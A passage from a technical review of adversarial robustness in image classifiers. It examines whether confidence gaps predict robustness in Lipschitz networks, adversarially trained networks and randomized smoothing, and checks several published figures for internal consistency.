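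The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general. It mainly suggests that the gap may be a poor guide to robustness against attacks in a norm the training did not cover. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test an L2NNN, so their results don't show which kind of network ranks images better under equal conditions.

### Confidence on images that are already attacked

The detection results use gaps on clean images. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) also measures softmax confidence on attacked images. It pairs each of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same design. It tests how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions on clean images, under PGD, and under Square, an attack that makes random changes and needs only the network's outputs. The table gives the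 AUROC for two of the designs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean images | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

On clean images, the ordinary networks did slightly better than the adversarially trained ones. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident in their mistakes than in their correct predictions, as in Kalita and Singh's experiment, while the adversarially trained networks were still less confident in their mistakes.

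Most of these robust networks were trained on PGD or similar attacks, so Square tests whether the benefit carries over to an unfamiliar attack. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that it largely does not. Averaged over all the pairs, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions under Square about equally well in robust and ordinary networks, and on the CIFAR datasets the ordinary networks were often more accurate. They suggest that adversarial training overfits to the attacks it uses.

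The paper's figures make this conclusion less certain, because the robust networks in its table do clearly better under the Square attack. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 11.5% accuracy under Square, compared with 42.3% to 56.6% for three adversarially trained versions.

Confidence may also be less reliable under a strong attack than the table suggests. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and reports an AUROC of 0.868 on clean images but 0.777 under a 100-step PGD attack. A variant of the training method raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 57.8%, but here too the more robust network was no better at ranking its predictions, with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.765.

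### An implausible calibration error

Grabinski and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, compared with 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 can't be a standard expected calibration error (ECE). In any group of predictions, accuracy and confidence differ by at most (1 − accuracy) + (1 − confidence), so the ECE, which averages these differences over all groups, has the same limit. Most of these ordinary networks were right on about 95% of clean images. With an average confidence of 98%, their ECE could be at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

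Their formula may explain the figure. It raises each group's error to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. They don't state p, which is 1 in the standard ECE. Even p = 2 would give at most √0.07, or about 0.26. As p grows, the result approaches the maximum calibration error, which a small group of badly calibrated predictions can push to 0.67. The figure probably reflects such a group, so it shouldn't be compared with other studies' ECEs. For reference, Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, measured an ECE of 0.091 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

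Adversarial training improves calibration in some sets of networks and worsens it in others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated the comparison with a similar set of networks and found an average ECE of 0.27 for ordinary networks and 0.09 for robust ones. Across a broader and more diverse set, however, adversarial training made calibration worse. One reason may be that robust networks tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examined 23 robust networks and found that they were generally right more often than their confidence implied. These differences in calibration don't affect margin consistency, which depends only on the order of the gaps.

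### Does training for larger gaps buy robustness?

Training directly for large gaps would avoid the compute needed for attacks, but it may not produce robustness, even if the two go together in adversarially trained networks. Qian and Wegman's MNIST network without a Lipschitz bound had huge gaps and no robustness. That is only one network, though, and later researchers have tried more careful methods.

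Brooks and colleagues studied a loss from 2018 that estimates each image's input margin as

(correct logit − highest other logit) / slope of that difference

and penalises images whose estimated margin is too small. Computing how each training step changes the slope would be expensive, so the method treats the slope as a constant. Training can therefore enlarge the estimated margin only by widening the gap, and gets no credit for making the network less steep.

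They applied this loss to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, then added parts of DyART one at a time. They tested every version at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the versions that did best under APGD-CE.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
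| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Margin loss after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| The same, with a steeper penalty on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Full DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The steeper penalty would look better than DyART if APGD-CE were the only attack, but it lost almost all of its robustness under AutoAttack. Large gaps may have made the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which would have stalled APGD-CE without making the network harder to fool. The pattern fits this explanation, but Brooks and colleagues didn't test it.

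When Brooks and colleagues replaced the formula with FAB, which estimates margins more accurately, accuracy under APGD-CE fell to 5.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. They suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes more accurately how a change in the weights would change the margin. DyART's robustness came with lower clean accuracy, more than 16 points below the ordinary network's.

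Khazem's method, MaCS, is designed to widen the gap and reduce sensitivity at the same time. It adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss, one when the correct class leads by less than 1 and another when slight noise or blur changes the predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the average gap rose from 2.31 to 3.64. The average change in the logits per unit of random noise fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of gap to sensitivity more than doubled. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can widen the gap, but it doesn't change this ratio.

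Khazem explains why this ratio matters by proving what is essentially Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee. But the theorem needs the steepest slope in any direction, while Khazem measures sensitivity as an average over random noise. The measurements also need checking, because the paper reports exactly the same average gaps for two different architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

MaCS did improve accuracy on images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Khazem compared it with three other training methods, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

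| Training | Average gap | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.31 | 20.0% |
| Focal loss | 1.89 | 20.9% |
| Label smoothing | 2.15 | 22.3% |
| Mixup | 2.52 | 23.2% |
| MaCS | 3.64 | 24.6% |

MaCS had the largest gap and the highest accuracy, but focal loss and label smoothing beat ordinary training with smaller gaps, so a larger gap was not necessary for better accuracy on corrupted images. Khazem also tested the gap penalty without the sensitivity penalty, but reports only clean accuracy and calibration for that version, so the gap penalty's separate effect on robustness is unknown. None of the MaCS networks was tested against an adversarial attack. One network from Brooks and colleagues classified nearly half of the images correctly under APGD-CE but almost none under AutoAttack, so better results on noise and blur are not enough to show that MaCS moves the decision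 boundary away from the images.

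## How meaningful is the confidence of later certified models?

In an L2NNN, a large confidence gap proves that a prediction is stable. In Qian and Wegman's tests, the gap also ranked images by robustness better than the proof guarantees. Later certified models have much stronger proofs, but it is less clear whether their confidence also predicts robustness beyond what those proofs guarantee.

### Larger guarantees than in 2018

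BRONet, the model from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, replaces the L2NNN's scaled weight matrices with orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every input exactly. Each matrix has the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and V is a smaller matrix that training can change freely. Multiplying by W reverses the part of the input that lies along the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), and both have a length of √10. The L2NNN's scaling was less exact, and often shrank signals more than the bound required.

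A network with orthogonal layers can still shrink the distance between inputs. Many Lipschitz networks use an activation called MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs. MaxMin never moves two points further apart, but it turns both (1, 3) and (3, 1) into (3, 1), so different images can end up with the same features.

BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255 to 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. When a network's vector of logits is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is the gap divided by √2, so these radii correspond to gaps of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Each accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a gap above the corresponding threshold, and the clean accuracy of 81.6% is the same share with a threshold of zero.

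Subtracting neighbouring figures shows how the certified radii are distributed. The table lists these differences for BRONet, two versions of the newer *LipNeXt*, and AOL, a design from 2022.

| Model | Wrong | Correct, radius below 36/255 | 36/255 to 72/255 | 72/255 to 108/255 | Above 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 28.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 18.4% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 14.7% | 42.5% |
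| LipNeXt | 15.0% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 15.5% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger and with synthetic training images | 7.3% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 55.8% |

AOL makes the most mistakes, but it has more images in the last column than BRONet or the smaller LipNeXt. A single certified accuracy can hide this kind of trade-off.

BRONet classifies about half of all test images correctly with a certified radius above 0.35. The L2NNN's average gap on CIFAR-10 gave a radius of 0.17, so guarantees have roughly doubled, although this compares a median with an average. Lipschitz networks now work on much larger problems too. A LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A second model, trained for larger radii, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1.

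### Is there a limit to the gaps?

BRONet's designers argue that Lipschitz networks can't learn arbitrarily large gaps. Their argument uses a margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls steadily to 0 as the gap of a correct prediction grows to a target τ, and stays at 0 beyond that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of this loss over n training images is at least

error rate on new images − 2ℜ − 3√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

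Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels. It is at most L/τ times the average L2 length of the images, so a small Lipschitz constant L keeps ℜ small. If ℜ is small, the margin loss on the training images can't be much lower than the error rate on new ones.

This limit is weaker than it may seem. The inequality is a rearranged standard result about generalisation, and it doesn't limit the gaps of correctly classified images. CIFAR-10 images have an average length of roughly 30, so with L = 1 and τ = 0.6 the formula only limits ℜ to about 50, although ℜ can never exceed 1 for this loss. The argument does suggest that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity to widen gaps, but LipNeXt's results with a larger network and more data suggest that earlier networks were not close to a fixed limit.

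This argument led BRONet's designers to use a different training loss. An earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the gap from the loss of every correctly classified image, much like the L2NNN's third loss term, so widening a large gap lowers the loss as much as widening a small one by the same amount. BRONet's logit annealing loss instead multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from its logit. With β = 2, the cross-entropy of an image with p = 0.9 is multiplied by 0.01, so training concentrates on images with smaller gaps.

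On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with annealing than with certificate regularisation. For BRONet on CIFAR-10, logit annealing made little difference, raising certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.2% to 70.6% and lowering it at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. Limiting the largest confidence gaps might make them less informative about which images are most robust, but we can't tell from these results.

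### Do the gaps predict more than the guarantee?

Running the binning test with certified accuracy would be circular. At a radius of 36/255, any BRONet bin with all its gaps below 0.20 would score zero, and any bin with all its gaps above 0.20 would score its clean accuracy. The steep drop would follow from the formula for the radius. Only an attack can show whether a larger gap also predicts greater robustness among images the proof doesn't cover.

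The main results for BRONet and LipNeXt give accuracy for the whole test set and don't break down accuracy under attack by confidence gap. They therefore don't show whether the ranking that Qian and Wegman found in L2NNNs also holds in these models.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how much robustness the proofs miss. Its CIFAR-10 networks share a design but were trained with different Lipschitz constants. The paper compares their certified accuracy at an L2 limit of 36/255 with their accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.5, about 3.5 times as large. The table's last column is average softmax confidence minus clean accuracy, in percentage points.

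| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | −23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | −13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | −3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | +1.5 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | +5.5 |
| No bound | 93.0% | None | 0.3% | +4.7 |

With a constant of 128, an image needs a gap of about 25.6 for a guarantee at 36/255, and fewer than 1% of images are classified correctly with a gap that large. Yet nearly a third of all images survived a much larger attack. The same attack changed almost every prediction of the network without a bound, so training with even a loose bound produced a far more robust network.

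This fits Qian and Wegman's explanation that networks are usually less steep near an image than the global bound allows. The gap could also carry much information beyond the guarantee, since most of the surviving images in the last bounded network have no useful certificate. But Chiron and colleagues' overall figures don't show which images survived, so we can't tell from them whether images with larger gaps did better.

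### Randomized smoothing

A Lipschitz bound restricts how designers can build a network. Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into a certified one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, no change smaller than the L2 radius

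R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. For a vote share of 95% it is 1.645, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.41. A share of 80% gives a radius of 0.21, and a share of 50% gives zero.

The formula assumes the worst possible original classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the cloud. The vote falls fastest if all the opposing votes lie beyond a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. If that boundary cuts off 5% of the cloud, it is 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the image by that distance puts the boundary through the middle of the cloud, which reduces the vote to 50%.

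The method can't test every possible noisy copy, so it uses a lower bound on p that holds with high probability. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% certainty, even a unanimous vote only shows that p is at least about 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing takes a lot of computation and its guarantees are only probabilistic, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one run and its guarantee is certain.

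In smoothing, confidence is the vote share, which determines the certified radius by construction. With σ and the number of copies fixed, sorting images by vote share also sorts them by certified radius. But their true input margins may come in a different order, because the certified radius assumes the worst possible classifier with that vote share, and the actual classifier is rarely that bad.

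The order can even change with a more detailed certificate. The simple formula assumes that every vote against the winner goes to a single rival. The fuller version uses the runner-up's share as well:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Suppose one image has a winning share of 60% and a runner-up share of 10%, and another has shares of 65% and 35%. At σ = 0.25, the simple formula gives radii of 0.06 and 0.10, while the fuller one gives 0.19 and 0.10.

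### Certifying the confidence itself

A vote share is different from the original classifier's confidence. A noisy copy classified as "cat" with a softmax confidence of 51% adds one vote, the same as a copy classified with 99%. One class could therefore get 95% of the votes, giving the image a large certified radius, even if the classifier is barely confident on any copy.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) plotted softmax confidence against certified radius for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found only a weak relationship. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and small radii, while many ImageNet images had low confidence and large radii. With 1,000 classes, softmax confidence can be low even when one class leads clearly, and many ImageNet images were tied at the maximum radius. The plots therefore show that softmax confidence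 is a poor substitute for vote share, but they don't show that the confidence gap would be equally poor.

Kumar and colleagues' solution is to average the softmax scores of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. They then certify a radius within which the average score of the predicted class stays above a chosen threshold. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose increasing score levels s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ.
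2. For each level sⱼ, estimate the share qⱼ of noisy copies that score at least sⱼ, and lower it slightly to allow for sampling error.
3. Apply the smoothing argument to each share. After a change of size R, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(qⱼ) − R/σ) of the copies still score at least sⱼ.
4. Multiply each remaining share by the step from the previous level (starting from zero) and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound on the new average score.
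5. Search for the largest R that keeps this bound above the threshold.

Using the whole distribution of scores, rather than only their average, can make the certified radius much larger. Suppose a classifier gives the predicted class a score of 0.55 on all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, and we want the average to stay above 0.5. If we know only the average, we have to allow for the possibility that 55% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0. The certified radius at σ = 0.25 is then about 0.03. Knowing that every sampled copy scored 0.55 raises it to about 0.29, even after allowing for sampling error at 99.9% certainty.

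The certificate shows that confidence will stay high, but not that it is justified. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Robust networks can be badly calibrated

A Lipschitz bound can make softmax confidence look far too low. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with ten classes gives one class a logit of 1 and the other nine a logit of 0. The gap of 1 guarantees that no change to the input with an L2 size below 0.71 can alter the prediction, which is a larger radius than most of BRONet's guarantees. But the softmax confidence is only e/(e + 9), or 23%.

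In Chiron and colleagues' networks, average confidence was 23 points below accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and 5.5 points above it with a constant of 128. Dividing all the logits by a suitable temperature after training can correct this mismatch without changing any certified radius.

The LiST training method adjusts the Lipschitz constant itself. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then divides the Lipschitz constant by that temperature. If the network is underconfident and the best temperature is 0.5, the constant doubles. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

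The resulting network had a calibration error of 0.8%, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 34.5%, compared with 62.1% for the network with a constant of 4. Chiron and colleagues then changed the loss to require larger gaps. Certified accuracy rose to 63.1%, clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%, and the calibration error was still low, at 1.2%. So two networks can be about equally well calibrated but differ greatly in robustness.

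### Attacks that change only the confidence

A classifier that is well calibrated on clean images may not remain so under attack. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted class. These attacks leave accuracy unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect them.

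They tried raising and lowering the loss on either the correct class or the predicted class. Raising the loss on the correct class is especially harmful in ordinary networks. When the prediction is right, this lowers its confidence as far as possible without changing the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, it moves probability away from the correct class, often raising confidence in the mistaken one. Both effects would also damage a ranking by confidence.

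The table shows calibration error before the attack and under the most harmful of the four versions.

| Network | Before attack | Under attack | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 18.8% | 8/255 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 8/255 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 3.7% | 47.2% | 2/255 |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 9.0% | 13.5% | 2/255 |

Adversarial training limited the damage but did not prevent it, and the adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated before the attack. They seem to have been underconfident, because an attack that raised confidence in the predicted class improved their calibration, reducing calibration error on ImageNet from 9.0% to 0.9%. But adversarial training doesn't always cause underconfidence, since the adversarially trained network in Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments was overconfident by 7.6 points.

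Emde and colleagues then asked how bad calibration could become for a smoothed classifier. They considered only predictions that are certifiably stable at the chosen radius and used Kumar and colleagues' method to find the possible range of confidence for each.

These ranges give an exact worst case for the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one). The worst case occurs when every right prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one has the highest. For example, a right prediction with a range of 0.7 to 0.9 contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a wrong one with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 contributes 0.8² = 0.64.

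The worst expected calibration error is harder to find because an attack can move an image from one confidence bin to another, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem in which a solver assigns every image to a bin and chooses a confidence within its permitted range. The solver may miss the worst combination, so its estimate could be too low and is not a strict guarantee. The estimate could also be too high, since the permitted ranges may include confidence values that no attack can reach.

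For CIFAR-10 models with close to the highest certified accuracy, the estimated worst calibration error was 10.9% at an L2 radius of 0.05 and 49.3% at a radius of 0.5. Training on attacks against calibration reduced the error at radius 0.5 to 41.3%. On ImageNet, this training improved results by only one or two points. A smoothed classifier's predictions can therefore be provably stable even when its confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy under attack.

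### Certifying calibration bin by bin

A single calibration error can hide problems at particular levels of confidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, therefore give each confidence bin its own bound on the difference between accuracy and average confidence under attack. Unlike smoothing, their method works on an existing network without noisy copies or retraining. The bound for a bin is

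error on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L × R

The second term allows for sampling error, where m is the number of images in the bin and α is 0.05. In the third term, R is the attack limit and L is the steepest slope of the confidence score at any image in the bin.

Bins with few images have loose bounds, because the sampling term rises from 0.04 for 1,000 images to 0.30 for 20. For a bin with 20 images, an error of 0.05 on clean data and a slope of 0.4, the bound at an attack limit of 0.1 is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.39, most of which comes from the small sample. Bins with equal numbers of images would avoid this, but Fillioux and colleagues found that such bins often nearly overlapped in confidence.

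The method also excludes images whose confidence is so close to the edge of a bin that an attack could push it out. With ten bins of width 0.1, an attack limit of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5, confidence could move by 0.05 in either direction, so every image would be excluded. These exclusions leave even fewer images in bins that already had few. Fillioux and colleagues used the same sampling term for every bin in their experiments because some bins had too few images for a stable estimate. That makes the bounds for the bins with the fewest images tighter than the formula justifies.

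The bounds are not strict guarantees, because CalCErt measures the slope only at the original image and the confidence may change faster nearby. In bins with confidence below 0.5, an attack could also make another class overtake the predicted one while the image stays in its bin. Accuracy would then change because of the attack, which the sampling term doesn't cover. This can't happen in higher bins, because the predicted class of an image that stays in its bin still has more than half of the probability.

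Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 medical image tasks at an L2 limit of 0.1. When test images resembled the images used to compute the bounds, the measured calibration error stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins for their main models. Using the error measured on attacked images as the bound worked in fewer than half of the bins. But CalCErt's bounds held partly because they were loose. For the two smaller transformer models, the bound and the measured error differed by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, depending on the model and the attack. A bin with excellent calibration could therefore have a bound too high to be useful.

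The bounds were much less reliable on three sets of organ scans in which the test images differed from the earlier ones. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the bounds held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

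## What can the confidence gap be used for, and where does that fail?

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful, because most uses of the confidence gap need only a cutoff. A system accepts predictions whose gap is above the cutoff. For the rest, it can send the image to a second classifier or a person, or return no prediction. These choices affect robustness very differently.

### Passing doubtful images to another classifier

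Qian and Wegman built hybrid classifiers that keep the L2NNN's prediction when its confidence gap is large and otherwise use a more accurate model.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap of the L2NNN | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Cutoff | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Images passed to the other model | 6.9% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the L2NNN alone | 98.7% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of the hybrid | 99.3% | 89.4% |

The L2NNN made many of its mistakes on images with small confidence gaps. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the hybrid made 1,020 fewer mistakes than the L2NNN alone, and the whole difference came from the 2,500 small-gap images it passed on. The L2NNN therefore made at least 1,020 of its 2,080 mistakes on those images, so its accuracy on them was at most 59%.

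Qian and Wegman call the loss of robustness "moderate" but give no figure. The loss in guaranteed robustness can be calculated, because the L2NNN's gap shrinks by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance. If the L2NNN is used alone, its prediction for an MNIST image with a gap of 2.8 can't change within a distance of 1.4. With a cutoff of 1.0, the guarantee extends only to (2.8 − 1.0)/2 = 0.9, because beyond that distance the gap may fall below the cutoff and the other model may classify the image. A cutoff t reduces the guaranteed radius of an image with gap g from g/2 to (g − t)/2. MNIST images above the cutoff lose 0.5, and a CIFAR-10 image with an average gap drops from 0.17 to 0.12. Images that start below the cutoff have no guarantee.

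The loss under a real attack is harder to predict. The attacker needs a single change that lowers the L2NNN's gap below the cutoff and fools the other model. If the other model is an ordinary network, fooling it is the easier part. Qian and Wegman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy after an attack of only 100 iterations at an L2 limit of 1.5. They report no attack on the whole hybrid, which we would need to measure the loss.

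The same cutoff increases protection if the low-gap images go to a person who isn't fooled by small pixel changes. An attacker then has to make the L2NNN choose a wrong class with a gap of at least 1.0. The attacker must erase the original gap of 2.8 and create one of 1.0 in favor of the wrong class, which takes a distance of at least (2.8 + 1.0)/2 = 1.9. The cutoff therefore raises the guaranteed radius from 1.4 to 1.9 with a reliable reviewer, but lowers it to 0.9 with a fragile second model.

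### Mixing two classifiers

Instead of switching between two networks, a system can average them. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine the class probabilities of a standard network and a robust one:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard + α × robust

Here α is a fixed weight between 0.5 and 1. The standard network's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it can reduce the lead of the correct class by at most 1 − α. The robust network contributes α times its lead. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's prediction as long as the robust network's lead is greater than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 for α = 0.6 and 0.25 for α = 0.8.

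If each of the robust network's probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of L, the guaranteed radius is

[lead − (1 − α)/α] / 2L

This has the same form as the hybrid's radius, with (1 − α)/α in place of the cutoff, but the lead is now a difference between probabilities instead of logits. If α = 0.8 and the robust network's lead on an image is 0.9, the image loses 28% of its radius.

Mixing helps because the robust network tends to be more confident in its correct predictions under attack than in its mistakes on clean images. Bai and colleagues measured the top class's average lead over the runner-up for two CIFAR-10 networks, using a 20-step PGD attack.

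| Network | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Attacked, right | Attacked, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.559 | 0.998 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.767 | 0.636 |

With α = 0.6, the standard network can change the robust network's prediction only where the robust network's confidence gap is below 0.67. That threshold is above the robust network's average gap when it misclassifies a clean image, but below its average gap when it classifies an attacked image correctly. The standard network can therefore correct many mistakes on clean images while overturning fewer correct predictions under attack.

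In three pairs of networks, the mixture halved the robust network's error rate on clean images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack. The attacks used only 10 or 20 steps of PGD, which Bai and colleagues themselves consider too weak to test a defence properly, so the true figure may be lower than 80%.

The mixture did less well on certified robustness. Bai and colleagues also used randomized smoothing for the robust part, and compared the mixture with a single smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. With the tighter of their two certificates, the single classifier certified more images. They suggest that smoothed classifiers often give correct answers with small confidence gaps, so the standard network can override them.

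### Choosing which images to check

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the gap to select the images that need closer examination, because attacking or formally verifying every new image takes too much computation for real-time use.

Reviewing the flagged images could still take a lot of work. The most robust CIFAR-10 network tested has a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 67.7%, so about 24% of the images are correctly classified but fragile. Some of the 8% it misclassifies are fragile too. The cutoff that catches 95% of the fragile images also flags 17.9% of the robust ones, so a reviewer would have to look at roughly 40% of all images.

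The review would mostly confirm correct answers, since the network classifies at least three quarters of the fragile images correctly. That may be worthwhile where attacks are likely or mistakes would have very serious consequences. Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that the input margin is an incomplete measure of danger. Two images can be equally far from the boundary even though far more of the possible changes would flip one than the other.

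A less demanding use of the gap is to estimate a network's robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues report that attacking a small subset is enough for margin-consistent networks. But a random subset also gives an estimate, so the gap's value here depends on how much it improves on that estimate.

Sampling equally from each confidence-gap bin can make an estimate of robust accuracy more precise. For Model A, the invented model from earlier whose robust accuracy is 40% overall and declines steeply across its bins, attacking 500 random images would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Attacking 50 images from each of the ten bins would reduce this to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 900 random images. For Model B, whose robust accuracy is nearly the same in every bin, sampling by bin would make almost no difference. It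 wouldn't bias the estimate either, so this use is safe even when the gap ranks images badly.

### An application to lung-cancer slides

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to microscope slides of lung tumours. Its networks sort the tumours into five growth patterns, which influence prognosis and treatment. Differences in staining and scanning can push a slide towards the decision boundary, so it would be useful to know which predictions are fragile.

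The dataset has 143 slides, cut into 203,226 patches. A network turns each patch into features, then takes a weighted average that favors informative patches. The last layer turns this average into logits, so each slide has one confidence gap. During training, slides with small gaps count more, and two extra loss terms separate the classes while preserving differences within each class. With the extra terms, the accuracy of one network, a ResNet-101, rose from 91.7% to 95.9%. On slides from another collection, the best network's accuracy was only 80.1%.

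Sabouri Rad and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training slides and 0.64 on validation slides between the confidence gap and the distance to the boundary in feature space. They present these as evidence of margin consistency, but the feature-space distance depends closely on the gap itself, and the correlations don't involve the input margin. A high correlation therefore gives some information about how evenly the last layer spaces the classes, but doesn't show how much a slide's pixels must change to alter its label.

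They don't attack any slides or test whether the gap would pick out the right ones for review. They could have done a simple test on the second collection, where at least a fifth of the networks' predictions were wrong and the gaps were available, by checking whether most of the mistakes had small gaps.

The accuracy gain is also less certain than it looks. If each slide counts once, as the paper states, the gain is about six of the 143 slides. The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of slides that only the first classifier gets right with the number that only the second gets right. The test statistic is the squared difference between these two numbers, divided by their sum. With a net gain of six slides, the difference is six and the sum is at least six, so the statistic can be at most 6, but the paper reports 16.42.

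### Detecting attacked images

These uses mostly assume that the system receives clean images. In ordinary networks, attacked images often have larger gaps than clean ones, so a cutoff can accept exactly the wrong images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proves that a Lipschitz bound prevents this for small attacks. If the vector of logits has a Lipschitz constant of L, and a change of L2 size d alters the prediction, then

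gap before the attack + gap after the attack ≤ √2 × L × d

The proof is nearly the same as the one for the guaranteed radius, except that the new top class must also lead the other classes by some margin.

A system that receives an image can't measure the gap from before any attack, but that gap can't have been negative. So if an attacker can make changes of size at most ε, a successful attack must leave a gap of at most √2Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, rejecting every image with a gap up to 0.71 catches every successful attack.

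However, the system also rejects clean images with small gaps. The paper tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and compared it with rejecting every image whose certified radius is below ε. Both rules caught every successful attack.

| L2 limit of the attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images rejected by the new rule | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 95.0% |
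| Clean images rejected for a small certified radius | 22.0% | 59.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% |

The lower rates in the first row are puzzling. The certified radius is the gap divided by √2L, so the gap is below √2Lε exactly when the radius is below ε. The two rules should therefore reject the same images on the same network, so the two rows can't both come from the rules as described.

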